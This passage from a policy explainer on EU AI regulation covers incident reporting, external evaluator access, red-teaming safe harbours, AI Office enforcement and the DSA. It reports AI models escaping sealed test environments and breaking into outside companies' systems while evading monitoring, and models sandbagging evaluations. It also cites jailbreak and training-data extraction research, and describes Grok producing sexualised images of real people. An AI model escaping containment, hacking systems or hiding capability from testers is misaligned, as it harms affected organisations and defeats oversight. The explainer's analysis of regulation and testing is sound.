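| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
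|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day deadline seems the closest fit for incidents like those of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

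In the initial report, the company describes when the incident happened, who suffered harm, what led to it and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Since the reporting deadlines depend on what a company knows, a company that looks less carefully for incidents may not have to report them until later, or at all. The European Commission's Code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to check sources such as media and police reports, social media and research papers, and to tell users and business customers how to report incidents. Finding incidents is harder for developers of open models, because other people run the models on their own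 computers. Near misses have no reporting deadline, although a company may have to update its model report after one.

### Should companies make these decisions?

One objection is that companies assess their own models, set the level of acceptable risk and decide whether to release the product. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, adds that some of these decisions are political. The law aims to protect interests such as public security, which are largely undefined and politically contested, yet it lets companies decide which risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision. Palumbo also finds no unified theory of how digital technology creates systemic risks for society. Without one, a regulator has no firm standard for checking a company's assessment.

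A company that fears people will use its model to manipulate voters could make the model refuse political questions, add warnings to its answers, or wait for evidence of abuse. Its choice affects what millions of people can ask and read, and people with different political views would choose differently.

EU constitutional law gives the objection some support. In Meroni v High Authority (1958), the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that institutions can delegate to other bodies. Courts must be able to review delegated decisions against objective criteria, and later case law reserves essential political choices for the legislature. A company's judgement about an acceptable risk to "society as a whole" might fail that test. But the Court has not ruled on whether this reasoning covers systemic risk management, and the Commission could answer that the Act gives companies a duty to manage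 their own products rather than a public power.

The practical argument for relying on companies is that they know their models best. Only the developer has the unreleased versions, the training records and the staff who built the model, and it can run tests long before an outsider has access. Fixed limits in the law could also be out of date within a year. The AI Office receives the full report and can ask for more samples from the tests, so the company does not have the final say on whether it has complied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. The Code encourages companies to put risk monitoring under an executive who is not responsible for research or product development.

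These are good reasons to leave much of the testing to companies, but weaker reasons to let them choose the thresholds. A developer's knowledge helps it estimate how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon, but gives it no special insight into how much of that risk the public should bear. The company also profits from a permissive threshold, while most of the people who could be harmed have no say in it.

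The AI Office can correct some of this by comparing the companies' frameworks and asking for a better justification if one company accepts much more risk than the others. Such comparisons are easiest for dangers like cyberattacks, where companies can give their models similar tasks, and harder for broad harms to society, where Palumbo's objection is strongest. The review may also come too late to prevent harm, since a company can release a model on the day it submits the report.

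## When may independent testers examine a model, and what protects them?

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the company lets them. Once the model is public, anyone can open an account and test it, but the company can close the account, and some tests carry legal risk. Signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter have promised access to some outside testers before and after release. Researchers without an invitation have much weaker protection.

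### Invited testing before release

Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip external testing for a given risk if the model is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In either case, it must justify the lack of external testing in its model report.

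A company could cause its search for evaluators to fail by offering poor terms. Evaluators might turn down a contract that gives them three days with the model or forbids them to publish, so the AI Office would have to look at the terms offered as well as how long the company advertised.

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets involved in the work. It counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company cannot control its conclusions.

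Evaluators must get adequate access for the test at hand. Where appropriate, this includes activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request), gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output) and the raw scores that determine each next word. It can also include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

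Suppose the evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone spread a disease. If they can test only the finished product and it refuses their questions, they learn only that the refusals work against the prompts they tried. With the version with few safeguards, they can measure how much help an attacker would get after getting around the refusals. The chain of thought may show that the model identified the questions as a test and gave less help than it could have.

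The Code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. The company must also supply relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power for long or repeated runs. It must provide engineering help too, because a software bug can make a model look less capable than it is. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass the test.

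### Invited testing after release

Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, again unless the model is as safe as a reference model. They can provide this access online, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. They must publish their criteria for selecting applicants.

Signatories to the European Commission's Code also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The promise holds as long as the evaluators follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

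| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | The company, which explains its choice to the AI Office | The company, using criteria it publishes |
| Access | Whatever the test requires, which can include the model's internal workings | The most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and available chains of thought |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No set period |
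| Use of the evaluators' data | No storage or analysis without permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk; no training without permission |
| Publication | Evaluators control it, within their confidentiality agreements | The company can delay it by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| Promise not to retaliate | None stated | Yes, on the conditions above |

This promise is a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects researchers acting in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. On its most natural reading, it covers only the evaluators a company has selected, so researchers who were rejected or never applied cannot safely rely on it. It is also unclear whether an evaluator could enforce the promise in court, since the Code is voluntary and the AI Office oversees it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups,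 has asked for future versions of the Code to include "robust safe harbor provisions" and more detailed guidance on external testing.

### Who is qualified and independent enough?

The Code's criteria are broad, and the company applies them first. The AI Office is therefore developing a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October. The experts were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its position may change, so evaluators do not yet have a settled standard.

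The scoring system concerns evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the Scientific Panel and the experts the Commission can appoint for its own compulsory evaluations.

Financial independence is hard to define because somebody has to pay for the work. An evaluator with 20 clients can afford to lose one, but a small firm that earns most of its income from a single developer cannot. Even an evaluator that takes no money may want the company to invite it back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, a standard for evaluators written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, cannot stop companies from using future access to influence evaluators. It also argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending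 job offers. The Code's ban on retaliation does little to protect future access, because a company that drops a critic can say it found someone better qualified.

### What testers have received in practice

Developers usually describe outside tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model to explain its abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names two outside evaluators in its chapters on alignment and monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its monitorability (how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour). Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also tested its alignment. These tests take up three or four of the roughly 50 pages in the two chapters. The evaluators may have done far more work than this, but most of the evidence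 in the card is OpenAI's own.

Testers have had varying amounts of time to examine models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, got access to OpenAI's o3 about three weeks before its release in April 2025. The Code, which the Commission published a few months later, recommends 20 business days, about a week more than METR had.

Access has often been shallow as well. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote in April that external evaluators typically get only black-box access, which limits how rigorous their tests can be and how far others can trust the results. The Code could improve this, but it requires deeper access only "as appropriate", and a company could argue that black-box access is enough for a particular test.

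Some evaluators now want to work inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access that senior staff have when they do comparable risk assessments, including internal systems, offices and private conversations with employees. The evaluators would also examine how the company trains and oversees its models and how it handles serious incidents, which they cannot learn by prompting a model. The signatories welcome public support for the idea from frontier companies, and the letter links to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella.

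The signatories attach conditions to their support. They want evaluators to be free to publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process, in which a company could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. They also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering. The AI Office is interested but has not adopted these terms. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop asks what embedded evaluators should be able to see and publish, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or wait out a cooling-off period.

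### How testing without permission can go wrong

Many useful tests begin without a contract. A journalist checking a chatbot's election answers, or an artist who suspects that an image generator copies films, can use an ordinary account but must first accept the company's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid users to get around safeguards or produce harmful content, and a safety test may require both. In 2024, Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* that researchers had found that the terms for popular models, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, often prohibited research into the models' weaknesses.

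The company can enforce its terms without going to court by banning a researcher's account. The artist Reid Southen investigated whether Midjourney's image generator produced infringing pictures. He said Midjourney banned him three times, the first time within eight hours of his posting the results, and that he lost nearly $300, according to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. He said Midjourney soon changed its terms to place the blame for infringing images on users. A ban can also end a study before it is finished, because the researcher can no longer repeat the tests.

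Computer-misuse law adds the threat of prosecution. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have, and it allows companies to sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in Van Buren v United States (2021), holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. A researcher who types a forbidden question into a chatbot therefore has a good defence. But the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

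Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it covers security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's racial bias or bad medical advice.

A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right when the person breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A recital adds that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. This helps a researcher who only breaks the terms, but is less certain to help one who uses a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), because a prosecutor might call the safeguard a security measure.

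Testers also face a separate problem under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, but the Office advised against it in October 2024. It accepted that the research mattered but found that the obstacles came mainly from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not remove.

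The refusal did not make AI safety research illegal. Section 1201 does not apply to a test that bypasses no technical lock. But researchers who are unsure whether a filter counts as a lock have no exemption to rely on, and the next round of exemptions is not due until 2027.

### The safe harbour proposal

Some of the researchers who faced these problems proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors. They asked AI companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that follows the company's policy for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue could still block their research by suspending their accounts.

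Companies already had programmes that gave selected researchers access, but the paper called them an inadequate substitute because they included too few kinds of researcher, had too little funding and were not independent of the companies' interests. It suggested that a trusted third party, such as a university, could vet researchers instead. An accompanying post by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, announced an open letter that called for the same protections, especially for closed models with millions of users.

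The paper also compared the policies of seven leading developers. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) noted a year later, in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, that none offered comprehensive protection. Large technology companies had long promised not to pursue people who reported ordinary security bugs, such as a fault that exposes customers' accounts, but these promises often didn't cover a model's behaviour. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers when it opened in 2023.

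Since then, developers have allowed some research on model behaviour, usually on narrow terms. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat GPT-5's safeguards on a set of biology questions. It chose the participants from applicants and people it invited, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants could attack the safeguards without risking a ban, but could not freely tell the public how well the safeguards worked.

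The Code's promise is broader because it covers publication as well as testing. It binds xAI and the full signatories with systemic-risk models, but not Meta. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to waive conflicting terms of service. Adoption is voluntary, so a researcher still has to check each company's policy before starting.

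### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw must decide whom to tell and when to publish. In 2023, a team that included Google DeepMind staff found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Under the Code, a signatory can normally delay publication by only 30 business days, or about six weeks.

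The software industry has established channels for reporting flaws, but AI developers had few equivalents for problems with a model's behaviour. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for researchers to record the system involved, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it could harm. It also called for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour.

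Their other proposal was a shared centre that would pass reports to every company affected. One jailbreak often works on several developers' models, and a flaw in a model can reappear in every product built on it. At present, a researcher may have to find the right contact at each company, and a company that isn't told about a flaw cannot fix it. The centre would need strong security, because attackers would want to steal its records of unfixed flaws.

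### Should companies decide who may test?

Companies have serious reasons to control access to their models. A biologist testing a model's safeguards and a terrorist looking for a recipe may type the same words, and the company cannot see their intentions. If it promised never to ban researchers, attackers could claim to be researchers. Deeper access adds further risks, because a stolen copy of a model's weights cannot be recalled, and a version without safeguards could help whoever obtains it do harm.

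Researchers reply that bans mainly deter people who obey rules. An attacker can open another account or download an open model, while a university researcher may have to stop because an ethics board or employer will not accept the legal risk. They also object to letting companies choose who tests their models. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

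The companies' argument is strongest for access to weights and to versions with few safeguards, where vetting is reasonable, although an independent body could do it. The argument is much weaker for products already on sale, because a researcher with an ordinary account can't do anything that other customers can't. A safe harbour for testing these products could still let a company block a dangerous answer, limit the number of requests or suspend an account while it checks a suspicious case. The researcher would need a quick appeal to someone outside the company, since a suspension of several months could end a project.

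## How can the EU's AI Office force a company to open its model?

Outside testing under the Code depends on the company's cooperation, but since August 2026 the AI Office has also had the power to compel companies to cooperate. Legally, this power belongs to the Commission, which uses it through the AI Office. The first major cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' computers. By early December, these cases had not gone beyond written questions.

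### From questions to fines

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs to check whether a provider complies | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a top-tier model | Demand access to the model |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | Order the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
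| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider breaks its duties, or fails to comply with the steps above, intentionally or through negligence | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can request information from a company under Article 91 without suspecting a violation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this the foundation of the office's other powers, because the office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about the models.

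The conditions for an evaluation are stricter. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. To check a provider's compliance, it must also have already tried to get the answer through requests for information. To investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model without requesting information first. In either case, it may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards.

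A company can end a case under Article 93 by offering commitments. Suppose the AI Office worries that a model makes cyberattacks easier, and the company offers to limit the relevant abilities to vetted users. The Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which also lets companies resolve a case without a formal finding against them. Commitments can reduce a risk years before a court would rule, but the public may never learn whether the company broke the law.

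The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of a larger turnover exceeds €15 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same limits apply to a company that refuses access, so it cannot count on a smaller fine by keeping evaluators out. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

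### What evaluators can see

Article 92 mentions source code and access through APIs, the connections that other software uses to send requests to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can also demand the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and their access can include everything the provider's own employees can reach. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks companies to grant similar access voluntarily.

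Evaluators who had the weights could remove a model's safeguards instead of relying on the company to supply a version without them. Access to the hosting infrastructure would let them check whether the model they received is the one customers use.

The Commission can demand only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so a dispute over a missing copyright policy would hardly justify demanding the model's weights. Its decision must also specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access and set a deadline.

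A company could also grant access but make it so slow that the evaluators finish only a fraction of their tests. The European Commission's regulation therefore allows a decision to set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. The provider must also ensure that technical limits do not materially hinder the evaluation.

The Commission can tell the provider to switch off logging as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Like the Code's limits on storing evaluators' inputs and outputs, this makes it harder for a company to tailor the model to the tests. But without logs, the company loses one way of noticing misuse or theft while outsiders have deep access to its systems. The regulation leaves practical conditions, such as whether evaluators work on the company's premises, to be settled in each decision.

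### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts. It can find experts through a public call, keep a standing list of those who responded, or use a separate procedure under the EU's financial rules. It can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly, which is probably the quickest route.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and keep sensitive information secure.

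A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many people who learned to test frontier models by working with developers. For example, the European Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn as a member of the Scientific Panel. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators named in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. If the Commission wanted to appoint Hobbhahn to evaluate an OpenAI model, it would have to weigh any recent contract between Apollo and OpenAI. The look-back also does not cover work an expert hopes to get from a developer in the future.

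The provider can object to an expert by submitting reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission's regulation does not give the provider a veto or suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. In testing under the Code, by contrast, the provider chooses the evaluators.

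### Emergency orders and the right to reply

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider broke the law. It therefore can't use this power against a dangerous model whose provider seems to have met all its duties.

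This is the closest the AI Office comes to being able to stop a launch, but the Office may learn of the danger too late because a company can submit its model report on the day of release.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. If the company asks to see the file, it receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed.

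The company's own staff cannot read the rest of the file, which might include a competitor's answers about its models. Instead, the European Commission's regulation gives access to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names in advance. They normally see the documents without redactions but must not share them with the company. No one on the company's side can see internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel.

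The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Every request for information restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case, for instance if the company breaks a binding commitment or if the decision to close it relied on misleading information.

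### How warnings reach the AI Office

Requests for information are more useful when the AI Office already knows roughly what to ask. The Scientific Panel is the office's main official source of warnings. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel.

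Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also report a model that appears to belong in the top tier. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. Article 92 specifically mentions alerts about risk as an occasion for an evaluation, but the Commission can decide not to act. The panel cannot demand information from companies itself, but it can ask the Commission to demand what it needs for its work.

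If a complaint from a company that builds on a model leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case. Since the summer, users have been able to report illegal conduct confidentially through a compliance tool, and industry workers have had a separate whistleblower tool, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation.

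An employee can reveal a test result or an incident that the company left out of its answers. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, to people who report violations of the Act. An engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce that protection against an American employer.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Pour Demain, a think tank that helped write the open letter on enforcement, considers the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. According to Christoph, the think tank recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that the unit for models with systemic risk is small and that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. By comparison, the Commission's Digital Services Act team had more staff to draw on and years of experience with competition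 cases. The AI Office must also supervise some AI systems, including those inside the largest platforms.

In response, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office on 31 July, according to McNeil. Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission can also use outside experts for individual evaluations.

The office can send out questions quickly. Within a month of gaining its powers, it had contacted more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). But 38 new staff is only about one per company, and checking the answers takes longer than writing the questions. An evaluation with access to a model's weights would need still more specialised work. Sending the first requests quickly is therefore weak evidence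 that the office could run several evaluations at once.

### The first cases

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

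OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacks before they told the public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said the companies would provide more information and the Commission would then see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The Commission's enforcement powers were to begin two days later.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarising a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system missed the models' behaviour and that an unrelated outage brought it to light about two months later. A developer cannot promptly report an incident it has missed, or disclose it when a regulator asks.

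According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the requests to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they covered security, including whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In a speech five days later, Virkkunen also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

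The panel had called a special meeting that day about loss of control. Its experts warned that leading developers were investing in increasingly powerful models without adequate security, and worried that many incidents might go unreported. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

Euronews made the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic public on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin, the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November, it asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since the incidents. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder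 to monitor.

The formal investigations that Bloomberg reported as imminent on 4 December could still be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet demanded access to either company's models in these cases.

Formal proceedings might not bring a quick result. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act within months of the Act's strictest duties taking effect in August 2023. Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early cases against platforms led to a fine in the first year.

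### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) could prevent the Commission from penalising the companies. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This lets developers look for dangerous abilities before release without meeting all the duties that apply to a finished product.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny, he also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Küsters likewise concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's duty to report serious incidents, because that duty applies to providers of models on the market and the model he considers was unreleased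 and being tested internally.

Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official thinks the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and believes this happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the public would want a regulator to step in, but it does not fit the wording of the exemption in Article 2(8) well. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model or put it to use, whatever harm the model causes elsewhere.

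Other parts of the EU AI Act give the Commission some support. Under one recital, providers should report any serious incident that the "development or use" of a model causes, and protect the model throughout its lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines treat that lifecycle as beginning with the main training run. However, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the guidelines are not binding.

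Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The models' accidental escape into real organisations' systems is hard to describe as such testing, because the Act defines the term as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

The Commission would have a stronger case over models that were already on the EU market. Faegre Drinker describes only one of the two OpenAI models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the incident, a rule about testing before release would not obviously protect OpenAI. Whether the model was already on the market matters for each of the Claude models too.

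According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the Act starts to apply to a general-purpose model once a company builds it into a system that it puts into service, even if only its own staff use the system. If engineers relied on an unreleased model for their daily work, the company might no longer be able to claim that it was only testing the model. A separate exemption covers models that exist solely for scientific research, but the paper interprets it narrowly, and it is unlikely to cover a model that a company plans to sell.

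According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would shift attention from the escape to the company's wider safety practices, which also affect the models it sells. The Commission would still have to show that the failure concerned a duty the company already had under the Act.

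Even if the Act applies, the companies could also argue that they should not be fined for the incidents they disclosed in July, because those incidents happened before the article on fines took effect on 2 August. The duties themselves had applied for a year by then.

Based on the Act's wording, the companies have the better argument when a model is unreleased and they used it only in tests, while the Commission has the better argument when the model is already on sale. In either case, the AI Office can ask a company how it secures the models it sells, and it has good reason to ask after a test goes wrong.

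Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents during testing, either in the Code or in guidance on Article 55. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. If Article 2(8) excludes these incidents from the Act, though, guidance cannot create a binding duty to report them. Companies could voluntarily accept such a duty by signing a revised Code, but binding those that refuse would require amending the Act.

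## How does the Digital Services Act cover AI features on large platforms?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers AI features through general duties and has no rules written specifically for chatbots. It entered into force two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provider of a designated service must assess and reduce the risks of the whole service, including the algorithms that rank posts and choose advertisements, and then publish the results. In 2026 the Commission fined two online marketplaces for assessing their risks badly. It also opened an investigation into the social network X over its chatbot, Grok.

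### The yearly cycle

Article 34 requires the provider to weigh five factors in its yearly assessment. PPC Land lists them as recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices. The provider must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages. A platform with its own chatbot would have to check, for instance, whether safeguards that work in English also work in Slovak. The provider must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over if the Commission or the national coordinator asks.

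Under Article 35, the provider must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it found. Examples in the article include redesigning a feature, testing and adapting algorithms, and prominently marking synthetic images and video. The provider chooses which measures to use, but it must consider how each one affects fundamental rights, because removing too much lawful speech is also a risk.

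A report by the US House Judiciary Committee argued that the Digital Services Act pushes platforms to remove lawful speech, even outside Europe. According to PPC Land, a Commission spokesperson called allegations of censorship "complete nonsense" and pointed out that 35% of users' challenges to moderation decisions succeed. This means that appeals work, but also that platforms get many of the contested decisions wrong.

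Under Article 42, the provider must send its risk report to the Commission and the national coordinator as soon as it is complete. The provider must then publish the report, that year's independent audit and its response to the auditor within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information from the public versions. The first designated services had to assess their risks by late August 2023, but the public could not read the results until late 2024.

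### Recommender systems and the advertising archive

Other articles require platforms to explain some of their AI to users. Under Article 27, all but the smallest online platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change the parameters. Article 38 adds that a designated service must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. On a video app, this version could be a feed of the most popular videos in the user's country.

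A teenager can learn from such an explanation that watch time affects her feed, but not why a particular video appeared in it. The explanation is also harder to write if a language model ranks posts by reading them, since the company may have no short list of criteria to publish.

Article 39 requires designated services to keep each advertisement in a public, searchable archive while it runs and for a year afterwards. The archive shows the advertisement's content, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. It has two weaknesses for research on AI-generated advertising. The article does not require platforms to record whether an advertiser used AI. And when a platform removes an advertisement because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the archive must leave out its content and the names of the advertiser and payer, so researchers looking for deepfake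 scams learn least about the ones the platform has caught.

### Assessing a feature before launch

A yearly assessment would come too late for a feature that reaches millions of people overnight, so the Act also requires an ad hoc risk assessment when a feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The Act does not define this term, so the company makes the first judgement. If the company decides that an assessment is necessary, it must send the report to the Commission, but it does not need approval to launch the feature.

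The European Board for Digital Services, in which the Commission and the national coordinators work together, says that providers must publish these ad hoc reports along with the yearly ones. But if a company considers a new feature harmless enough not to need an ad hoc report, outsiders may have nothing to read about the feature until the next yearly cycle.

The Commission has used this duty successfully once. In April 2024, it opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission could act quickly because it only had to ask for the risk assessment TikTok should already have done, without first proving that the rewards had harmed anyone.

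### What happened with Grok

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also owns X. People can use Grok in a separate app or on X, either in a tab or by tagging @grok under a post. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photos of real women and children, and it produced images of them undressed or in sexualised poses. The @grok account spread many of these images by posting them in public replies.

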